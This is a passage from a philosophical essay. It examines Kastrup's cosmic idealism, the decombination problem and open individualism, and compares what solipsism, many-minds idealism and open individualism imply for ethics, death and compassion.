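Kastrup's most striking evidence comes from a German patient known as B. T. *Blind und sehend in einer Person* (Waldvogel, Ullrich and Strasburger, 2007) describes her case in detail. She had lost her sight after a head injury and came to psychotherapy at 33 with a guide dog. An eye clinic had found that her eyes were healthy and that her brain responded normally to flashes of light but showed no detectable response to patterned images. Doctors had diagnosed damage to the visual cortex. During therapy she showed more than ten personalities, with different names, ages and voices. In the fourth year, one of them, a teenage boy, suddenly recognized words on a magazine cover. Over the following months, more personalities regained their sight while others stayed blind, and she could switch between sight and blindness in seconds.

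Waldvogel and colleagues tested her during this period. She watched a screen where the black and white squares of a checkerboard kept swapping, while an electrode at the back of her head recorded her brain's response. They used large and small squares and two speeds of change, and averaged 32 responses for each recording. When a sighted personality was in control, they found a clear response of more than 10 microvolts about 105 milliseconds after each change at the slower speed. They then called a blind personality by name and found no reproducible response at either speed or square size. To rule out tiredness, they tested her in the order sighted, blind, sighted. An observer checked that her eyes stayed open and pointed at the screen.

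Kastrup cites a later report on the same patient, Strasburger and Waldvogel's *Sight and blindness in the same person* (2015). It suggests that her brain blocked visual signals at an early stage, possibly in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes to the cortex. This fits a brain-scanning study by Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues, *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* (2010), which found that activity in her thalamus and primary visual cortex was absent in the blind state and normal in the sighted one.

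These results come from one patient, and people without the disorder can also change this kind of brain response. In *Deliberate alteration of the visual evoked potential*, 7 of 12 normal subjects deliberately produced abnormal responses, six of them by focusing as if on something close. In *Voluntary Alteration of Pattern Visual Evoked Responses*, researchers asked 42 people to keep looking at a pattern but ignore it, and the response disappeared in eight of them. Waldvogel and colleagues argue that if B. T. had merely let her eyes go out of focus, the small squares should have affected the result differently from the large ones, but they did not. They accept that they cannot completely exclude such interference. The science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain*, is impressed by the case but wants further tests to rule out defocusing.

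Kastrup has to show that one alter can have an experience while another, at the same time, has no access to it. Even if the blindness was genuine, it is not enough to show this. If B. T.'s brain blocked the signals early, probably nobody saw the checkerboard while a blind personality was in control. A single subject who could see at some times and not at others would explain the results equally well.

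Kastrup relies on other cases as evidence of simultaneous experience. Morton Prince, an American physician, had a patient he called Miss Beauchamp. One of her personalities apparently remained conscious and active while another dealt with the world. The philosopher Stephen Braude notes that alters sometimes compete for control of the body or play tricks on each other. If these descriptions are right, Schrödinger was wrong to say that split personalities only take turns. But an alter who claims to have been watching all along might be mistaken. And two simultaneous streams of experience could still belong to one subject, as Zuboff argued about the divided brain.

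In *Alters of the Cosmos* (2018), on the blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins accepts that the disorder is real but asks why a patient's alters don't each get their own body. We might expect them to if the universe forms people by literally the same process. Kastrup's theory implies that a body is what a dissociated part of the universe looks like from outside. A patient's alters are parts of something that already looks like a human body, so Kastrup expects them to look like patterns of activity in its brain. He points to a 2014 study in which brain scans of patients differed from those of actors imitating the disorder. This answers Hankins's question but makes the two cases less alike, because a patient's alters share one brain and one body, whereas Anna and Ben share neither.

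### The decombination problem

Philosophers who think that everything consists of tiny minds have to explain how these could combine into a mind like Anna's. A believer in one cosmic mind has the reverse difficulty, known as the decombination problem. Miller (2017), in *Can Subjects Be Proper Parts of Subjects?*, states it precisely, using two features of consciousness that he finds in the work of William James. In his terms, experiences are *unified* if someone has them together, and *bounded* if they are also unified with nothing else. Miller's argument, slightly simplified, is as follows:

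1. The cosmos is a subject, and Anna and Ben are subjects who are parts of it.
2. Every subject's experiences at a given moment are unified and bounded.
3. The experiences of the cosmos include Anna's and Ben's, so Anna's are unified with Ben's.
4. Anna's experiences are bounded, so they are not unified with Ben's.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so step 1 is false.

McTaggart thought it evident that no self could be part of another, whereas Miller derives this conclusion from his view of what subjects are. Miller doesn't regard the conclusion as final, and suggests that a defender of the cosmic mind could distinguish absolute from relative unity. Anna's and Ben's experiences might then be unified for the cosmos but not for Anna. Yetter-Chappell needed something similar when she denied that being joined in one consciousness is transitive.

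Open individualists reject step 1, because they don't think Anna and Ben are smaller subjects inside a larger one. They believe one subject has both Anna's experiences and Ben's, without having them together. But step 2 would rule out their view as well, since it gives each subject only one unified set of experiences at a time. They have to deny that subjects are essentially bounded, and Zuboff's divided brain case is an argument for denying it.

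### Kastrup's reply

In *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, Kastrup (2020) answers that we know decombination is possible because it happens in dissociation, where one mind believes itself to be many. He adds that it doesn't matter if this belief is an illusion, since he only has to explain why Anna and Ben *believe* they are separate.

But there is more to explain than the belief that we are separate, because Anna could become convinced that she and Ben are one subject and still not feel his toe. Kastrup's explanation is that dissociation cuts the links between their experiences, but this raises a problem about the cosmic subject. If it still has all the experiences together, then Anna's are unified with Ben's after all. If it doesn't, it has broken up into Anna, Ben, billions of other organisms and whatever consciousness lies outside them. Kastrup can still say that they are all made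 of one consciousness, but that is a claim about what minds are made of, which many-minds idealists could accept.

He could avoid the dilemma by saying that one subject has every alter's experiences without having them together. Miller's argument would then count against him only if subjects are essentially bounded. But he would have to give up his claim that different alters are different subjects.

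### Shani's vortices and Albahari's awareness without a subject

Itay Shani, whose work Kastrup builds on, compares finite minds to vortices in an ocean. According to Kastrup, Shani's 2015 theory holds that each finite subject gets its general character from the whole. The cosmos can experience and has a basic sense of being someone to whom things appear, so Anna and Ben share these features. They differ because each is a different local pattern of activity. Shani places the smallest vortices at the level of elementary particles and thinks they combine into subjects like us.

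Kastrup objects that local concentration does not explain privacy. When he concentrates on the words he is writing, he can still see things at the edge of his visual field. He also doubts that an electron has enough going on inside it to become absorbed in its own concerns. And because Shani divides one mind into particles and then builds people out of them, he has to solve both the combination and decombination problems. Shani and Keppler later developed a version in *Beyond Combination* based on stochastic electrodynamics, a physical theory in which a fluctuating electromagnetic field fills all of space. They too ground the experiences of ordinary subjects in an all-pervading cosmic consciousness.

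Shani's vortices are real subjects, so his theory places many subjects within one consciousness. Sharing a sense of being "I" does not make them one subject, just as two vortices with the same kind of spin are still two. The same objection applies to Zuboff's argument that all experience is mine because it all has immediacy.

Miri Albahari, a philosopher who draws on Advaita, accepts cosmic consciousness but denies that it is a subject. *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* presents her view as a natural successor to theories of a cosmic subject, because it avoids the problem of deriving subjects from a subject. If a subject needs a point of view, and the fundamental awareness has none, then no cosmic point of view has to include Anna's and Ben's, and Miller's argument fails because its first premise is false.

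Albahari still has to explain how points of view arise from an awareness that has none. That may be easier than fitting one point of view inside another, but it is not obviously easy. Her answer also doesn't give us a single subject, since it says there are none at the fundamental level and many at the level of Anna and Ben. To turn it into open individualism, someone would have to argue that the fundamental awareness is the subject of everyone's experiences, which Albahari denies in order to escape the problem.

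### Would one cognition perceive everything at once?

Śāntarakṣita, an Indian Buddhist of the eighth century, raised an older objection to a single consciousness. Awakening to Reality's *Santaraksita and Kamasila text refuting Unchanging Consciousness* reproduces a translation of his verses with a commentary by his student Kamalaśīla. Śāntarakṣita says that opponents who believe in one eternal cognition make only a slight error. Kamalaśīla explains that it is reasonable to believe only in cognition but a mistake to call it eternal. Anna sees a colour and then hears a sound. If a single unchanging cognition revealed both, it would always be there to reveal them, and she would perceive them at the same time, which Kamalaśīla compares to seeing the various colours of a bedspread.

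Śāntarakṣita was writing about successive experiences, but his reasoning extends to different people. If one cognition reveals both the oak and the pain in Ben's toe, the two should appear together. This objection is close to Miller's problem, and it applies to anyone who believes in a single all-inclusive experience. It doesn't apply in the same way to open individualists, because they don't think the one subject has all its experiences together.

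Śāntarakṣita's opponents could reply that seeing and hearing are successive states of the one cognition. He answers that nothing eternal can have different states, and Kamalaśīla defends this with a dilemma. If the states are not different from the cognition, either the cognition comes and goes with them or they are as eternal as it is. If they are different from it, there is no reason to call them its states, and the cognition is no longer the only thing that exists.

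The dilemma applies to Kastrup, who says experiences are no more distinct from cosmic consciousness than a dance is from the dancer. He adds that experiences can come and go even if consciousness never changes. But a dancer does change, by moving. Kastrup can drop the suggestion that consciousness is unchanging and lose very little, because most of us think a thing can last while its states change. Śāntarakṣita would reply that only a series of states then lasts, which is the Buddhist view.

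Advaitins cannot concede this so easily, since they hold that Brahman never changes. Śāntarakṣita argues that they cannot explain liberation either. As Kamalaśīla explains, if the one cognition is always mistaken, nobody can be freed from error, and if it is always correct, nobody was ever in error. A Buddhist who believes each person has a separate series of cognitions can say that one person's series becomes clearer while another's stays confused. The Advaitin may answer that bondage is only an appearance, but Kamalaśīla asks what this appearance depends on. Anna's impression that she is separate from Ben is itself an experience, so a believer in one unchanging consciousness must explain how that consciousness could gain or lose it.

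## What does each answer imply about other people?

It matters to both Anna and Ben whether they are really separate. We can compare what the three views imply about four cases: a stranger in pain, an exact duplicate of Anna, Anna's own death, and a person she will never meet. For each case, we can ask whether there is an experience, whose it is, and whether it depends on Anna.

If open individualism is true, "Does this depend on Anna?" is ambiguous, because "Anna" could mean the one subject or the human being. Ben's toothache depends on the one subject, since every experience needs a subject, but it would hurt just as much if the human being Anna had never existed. In the table, "Anna" means the human being.

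| Case | Solipsism | Many-minds idealism | Open individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger in pain | No pain, only Anna's sight of someone wincing | A pain that is the stranger's and does not depend on Anna | A pain that Anna's subject feels in the stranger's life; it does not depend on Anna |
| An exact duplicate of Anna | A lookalike with no experience | A second experience, which is the duplicate's and does not depend on Anna | For Zuboff, one experience in two places, which would outlast either body |
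| Anna's death | If her experience stops, there is no more experience | Other people's experiences continue, and are still theirs | Other people's experiences continue, and Anna's subject has them |
| A person Anna will never meet | Nobody, not even a figure in her experience | Experiences that are that person's and do not depend on Anna | Experiences that Anna's subject has in that person's life; they do not depend on Anna |

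Solipsism is more extreme about people Anna will never meet than about a stranger she sees wince. If she tips poison into a river and walks away, a narrow solipsist has to say that nothing happens downstream. An idealist who believes in many minds will say that people there fall ill. Some idealists say that an unseen oak consists in what people would see if they looked. Perhaps it does, but the pain of people downstream does not consist in what Anna would see if she visited, so it needs a different explanation.

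### Duplicates

Idealists who believe in many minds can disagree about whether Anna could have an exact duplicate. Berkeley's God could presumably create two spirits and give them the same ideas. McTaggart would object that no two selves are exactly alike, so a duplicate with Anna's looks and memories would still have to differ from her in some quality, even if nobody could detect it.

Zuboff thinks that two brains in exactly the same state share one experience, so he would say that nothing is lost if one of two perfectly matched Annas dies painlessly while the other goes on living. He adds that the duplicate could live billions of years earlier or later, because its experience would still seem to come next.

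Other open individualists can reject this and say that there are two experiences but that one subject has both. The difference matters if both duplicates are in pain. On the two-experience view, a doctor who treated only one of them would relieve half the pain, whereas on Zuboff's view the same pain would still exist in the other.

### Death

If Anna is an idealist solipsist, her body is one of the things that appear to her, so she has no guarantee that her experience will stop when her body dies. If it does stop, nothing remains. Wittgenstein writes in the *Tractatus* that at death the world does not alter but comes to an end.

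If there are many minds, other people's experiences continue whatever happens to Anna's. Whether hers continues depends on what connects her stream of experience to her brain. An idealist who agrees with Meixner that this connection is a contingent fact can accept that her experience ends when her brain stops working. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, McTaggart thought that although time is unreal, we have good grounds for saying that each of us lived before birth and will live again after death.

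Zuboff calls death, understood as the end of a person, an illusion. He became anxious about death in 1961, after his Latin teacher described watching someone die beside a highway and he saw a war film in which soldiers attacked a machine-gun nest one by one. A story by Arthur C. Clarke had already made him wonder whether an infinite universe would contain duplicates of him. He then decided that these duplicates would *be* him, so his life would continue wherever its pattern did. Later he decided that the pattern didn't have to match, and concluded that he has every conscious life.

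Zuboff's early idea offers a different consolation from his later one. Suppose Anna dies on her way to visit Ben. On the early idea, her own story goes on if a duplicate of her somewhere completes the visit. On the later idea, other people's lives are also hers, but if there are only other people, nobody remembers her childhood or finishes what she was working on, and those may be the things she was afraid of losing. She doesn't move on to these other lives when she dies, because Zuboff denies that there is a moving present, so they are already hers. They include the worst lives, so an open individualist who finds this comforting also has to accept that she suffers every painful death.

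### Could an observation decide between many subjects and one?

Many-minds idealists and open individualists both expect the stranger to wince and Anna to feel nothing. Zuboff doesn't think that sharing a subject allows people to communicate, so an experiment that found no telepathy would not count against his view. One that did find telepathy would not support it either, because in McTaggart's theory selves perceive one another directly and are still distinct.

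A more promising test would be to join two streams of experience. Suppose surgeons connected Anna's and Ben's brains to produce a single stream, with memories of both childhoods. The person who woke up might say, "I was both of them all along." In *A Justification of Moral Values*, Zuboff says that if his consciousness expanded to include everyone else's, he would discover that their experiences had already been his. But a closed individualist can say that two subjects have become one, or that a new subject has inherited two sets of memories. Remembering Ben's stubbed toe from the inside would not show who felt the pain, because the memory would seem the same if the surgeons had copied it from somebody else.

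It seems that no observation of other people could decide the question. Zuboff would say that Anna's own existence is evidence, but that depends on disputed rules for weighing hypotheses by the observers they imply. The two views might still give people different reasons for action.

### Can a solipsist wrong anyone?

In *Moral Borders* (2004), a chapter of *I Am You*, Kolak explains that on the ordinary view, calling something a person implies that it has rights. Killing a man for his seat on a park bench violates his rights, while swatting a fly so that you can sit there in peace violates none. A solipsist thinks the man has no mind, so on her view she cannot wrong him. He has even less of a claim to moral concern than the fly has on the ordinary view, since the fly might feel something. Hare's egocentric presentism does not have this result, because it allows that other people have experiences.

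A solipsist can still have reasons to behave kindly. Insulting people leads to unpleasant scenes, and she may enjoy feeling generous. But these reasons no longer apply when kindness requires a sacrifice and she will never see the results. Zuboff imagines a man called Gyges, after a character in Plato, who will receive £10 if he presses a button that kills a distant stranger. Nobody will find out, and a hypnotist can make Gyges forget what he did or remember it as saving a life. If he wants only a warm feeling from kindness, he should press the button and visit the hypnotist.

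Zuboff thinks ordinary sympathy is concern for how other people's lives actually go. He has a brother across the Atlantic, and would rather have a false belief that his brother is doing badly than a false belief that he is doing well. A solipsist cannot make sense of this preference, because for her there is no brother whose life could go better or worse than she believes. She also cannot borrow Kant's argument that we should treat animals kindly because cruelty to them makes us crueller to people, since on her view there are no other people.

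Her own uncertainty gives her a better reason not to press the button. Suppose Anna is 99% confident that solipsism is true. If she presses the button, she accepts a 1% chance of killing someone in exchange for £10, which most people would consider terrible. So someone who thinks only that we cannot *know* whether other minds exist has nearly as much reason to be considerate as anyone else. Only someone who is virtually certain that no other minds exist can ignore the risk.

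### Self-interest without limits

According to open individualists, if Gyges presses the button, he ends one of his own lives for £10. Zuboff concludes that self-interest should extend to every conscious organism. He adds that altruism would be impossible, because there would be nobody else to be unselfish towards. Many moral traditions treat self-regard as the main obstacle to goodness, as Moran (2025) observes in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, but Zuboff keeps it and widens what counts as the self.

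Kolak believes that open individualism provides a foundation for a global ethics. In the preface to *I Am You*, he quotes the physicist Freeman Dyson, who came to the same view at school and called it Cosmic Unity. Dyson thought that war would stop being a problem once people understood that in killing others they were killing themselves. But wars might continue even if everyone accepted this, since people often smoke or drink too much although they know that they themselves will suffer for it.

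A deeper objection is that self-interest may follow the stream of experience rather than the subject. When Anna dreads the dentist, she expects the pain to occur in her current stream, and the pain of Ben's dental work will never occur there. Zuboff answers that evolution explains this attitude without justifying it. Animals that cared especially about their own organism's future tended to survive, whether or not each organism had its own subject. If we had reproduced by splitting in two, we would probably have evolved some convenient attitude towards the resulting organisms, perhaps treating them as offspring.

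But evolution presumably also gave Anna her concern for her own future. If that origin makes us doubt the limits of her concern, it may also make us doubt the concern itself, and then there would be nothing to extend to other people. Zuboff could reply that whoever feels a pain can tell that it is bad. That is a reason to relieve pain wherever it occurs, but we would have the same reason if there were eight billion subjects instead of one.

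Zuboff has developed a moral theory that does not require open individualism. He argues that we really want only what we would want if we had a perfect grasp of what we were doing. Someone who reaches for a cup of hot mud, thinking it is chocolate, does not really want to drink the mud. To have a perfect grasp of an action that affects Ben, Anna would have to feel everything Ben would feel, with all its force. Zuboff concludes that her real desires give his pain as much weight as her own, even if they are distinct people. A critic can reply that Anna might fully grasp Ben's pain and still care more about her own. Zuboff says that caring less about Ben's pain would discount something just as real as hers, but the critic can agree that both pains are real and still ask why Anna should care about them equally.

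Parfit reached a similar attitude by arguing that a single life is less unified than we tend to think. He wrote that he had once seen his life as a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. After he changed his view of personal identity, the walls disappeared, and he cared less about the rest of his own life and more about other people's. So people can come to care about everyone without believing that there is only one subject. Open individualism adds an argument that even someone who cares only about himself should care about others, because it holds that they are also him.

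Neither of Zuboff's theories requires Anna to spend all her time on strangers. He thinks that most lives would go badly if everybody did so, and that we usually know best how to look after ourselves and the people close to us. He also says that the one subject should make some allowance for individual ambitions, even though they are mistaken, because its happiness in each life partly depends on them.

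### Is retribution a mistake?

Suppose Ben robs Anna and goes to prison. Zuboff thinks Ben's sentence makes no sense as retribution, because the subject who serves it is also the subject he robbed. A retributivist could reply that the sentence still punishes the guilty party, since the same subject committed the robbery, but imprisoning Anna or a passer-by would punish that subject too. Retributivists want to punish the guilty and spare the innocent, which is impossible if everyone is the same subject.

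An open individualist could attach guilt to Ben's stream of experience, which contains the decision to rob Anna. But it then becomes harder to object when Anna attaches her self-interest to her own stream. On either view, there are other reasons to imprison Ben. He can't rob anyone on the street while he is in prison, and his sentence may deter others.

Schopenhauer drew a different moral from the unity of all beings. He wrote in *The World as Will and Representation* that the tormentor and the tormented are one, so the tormentor shares in the pain and the victim shares in the guilt, though each believes otherwise. He called this eternal justice. Zuboff avoids the conclusion that every victim is guilty, because he thinks our ordinary notion of moral responsibility depends on a false distinction between persons.

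People who believe in many minds can reject retribution too. McTaggart opposed vindictive punishment because he thought pain is bad in itself, even when the person deserves it. Empty individualists have another reason. Qualia Computing's *One for All and All for One* (2019) points out that when you raise your hand, the act happens at a particular time and place, and the one who raises it is not a being that lasts for decades. If the agent lasts only as long as the act, the one who robbed Anna no longer exists when Ben goes to prison.

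### An hour of severe pain

Suppose one person can undergo an hour of severe pain, with a badness of 8, so that ten others each avoid an hour of mild pain, with a badness of 1. The trade reduces the total badness from 10 to 8, so someone who only adds up pains will favour it. But the person who suffers can complain that she would bear 8, while none of the others would otherwise have borne more than 1.

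John Rawls explained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) why this complaint matters. One person can reasonably accept a loss now for a greater gain later. Utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as though everyone's gains and losses belonged to a single person. Rawls objected that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously.

An open individualist can answer that the gains and losses belong to one subject. If all eleven lives are mine, I face either one hour of severe pain or ten hours of mild pain. Choosing the severe hour is like having a tooth pulled to avoid a long ache. The usual objection, that we are sacrificing one person for others, would not apply because every life involved would be mine.

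Still, the life that contains the severe pain contains none of the relief in the other ten, whereas a dental patient gets to enjoy the rest of the week and can remember that the pain was worth it. Steuwer argues in *One by One* that respecting the separateness of persons requires us to consider each person's point of view separately. An open individualist who believes that one subject occupies all eleven points of view can still accept that there are eleven of them.

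The open individualist can reply that a patient having a tooth pulled does not feel her later relief either. If a drug then made her forget the extraction, most of us would still think she had chosen sensibly. This suggests that a benefit can compensate a subject for a harm even if the subject never experiences the two together. A closed individualist will say that the patient's two experiences at least belong to one continuing life. They disagree over whether we owe compensation to the subject or to the life, and showing that there is only one subject does not settle this.

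Even if we owe it to the subject, the trade may be wrong. Someone choosing only for herself can prefer ten hours of mild pain to one hour of agony, because she thinks intensity matters more than the total. And if the person facing the hour of agony refuses, the other ten cannot overrule her by saying that they are all the same subject, because she is that subject as much as they are. Zuboff thinks individual rights depend on a mistaken view of persons, but a rule against forcing people into such trades could still protect the one subject when others misjudge whether a trade is worth making.

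McTaggart shows that someone can believe in distinct selves and still add up their gains and losses. He measured the value of the universe by the total value of its parts, and accepted that millions of lives barely worth living might be better than a few splendid ones. A solipsist has nothing to add up, because on her view no one else's pain exists. Anna should therefore refuse if she is the one who would suffer severely, and accept if she is one of the ten who would suffer mildly.

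### Love and compassion

McTaggart thought love could exist only between distinct selves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that we love a person and not the person's qualities. For example, Ben's sense of humour may cause Anna to love him, but she loves Ben himself, and she can love him without thinking he is good. This helps to explain why she would not accept a duplicate with the same sense of humour in his place.

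If McTaggart is right that nobody can literally love themselves, and open individualism is true, there is no love anywhere. By his standards this would be an enormous loss, because he thought that enough love would outweigh any amount of any other good. An open individualist can reply that Anna's tenderness towards Ben would feel the same and make her treat him just as well. McTaggart would say that her feeling rests on a mistake, since she takes Ben to be someone else. The loss would give us a reason to hope that there are many selves, but it wouldn't be evidence that there are.

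Schopenhauer instead based ethics on the unity of all beings. In *On the Basis of Morality* (1840), he argued that only actions motivated by compassion have moral worth. He found it mysterious that another person's suffering could move us as directly as our own. He explained this by claiming that space and time make one reality appear as many individuals, and that a compassionate person recognizes their own inner being in the sufferer. He connected this recognition with a saying from the Upanishads, "This art thou."

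Schopenhauer calls the one reality the will, a blind striving that is not itself a conscious subject, so his view differs from open individualism. He also rejects the theory that compassion comes from briefly imagining that another person's pain is ours. He says we remain aware throughout that the other person is the one suffering. The philosopher Max Scheler later objected in *The Nature of Sympathy* (1923) that feeling for another person presupposes that another person exists. If Ben's pain is really Anna's, her compassion looks like self-pity.

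Zuboff accepts something like this when he says that altruism would be impossible. Schopenhauer cannot accept it so easily, because he denies that self-interested actions have moral worth. He could say that egoism is concern for the individual who appears in space and time, and that compassion extends beyond that individual. An idealist who believes in many minds can explain compassion more simply. Anna knows what pain is like, believes that Ben is in pain, and wants it to stop for his sake.
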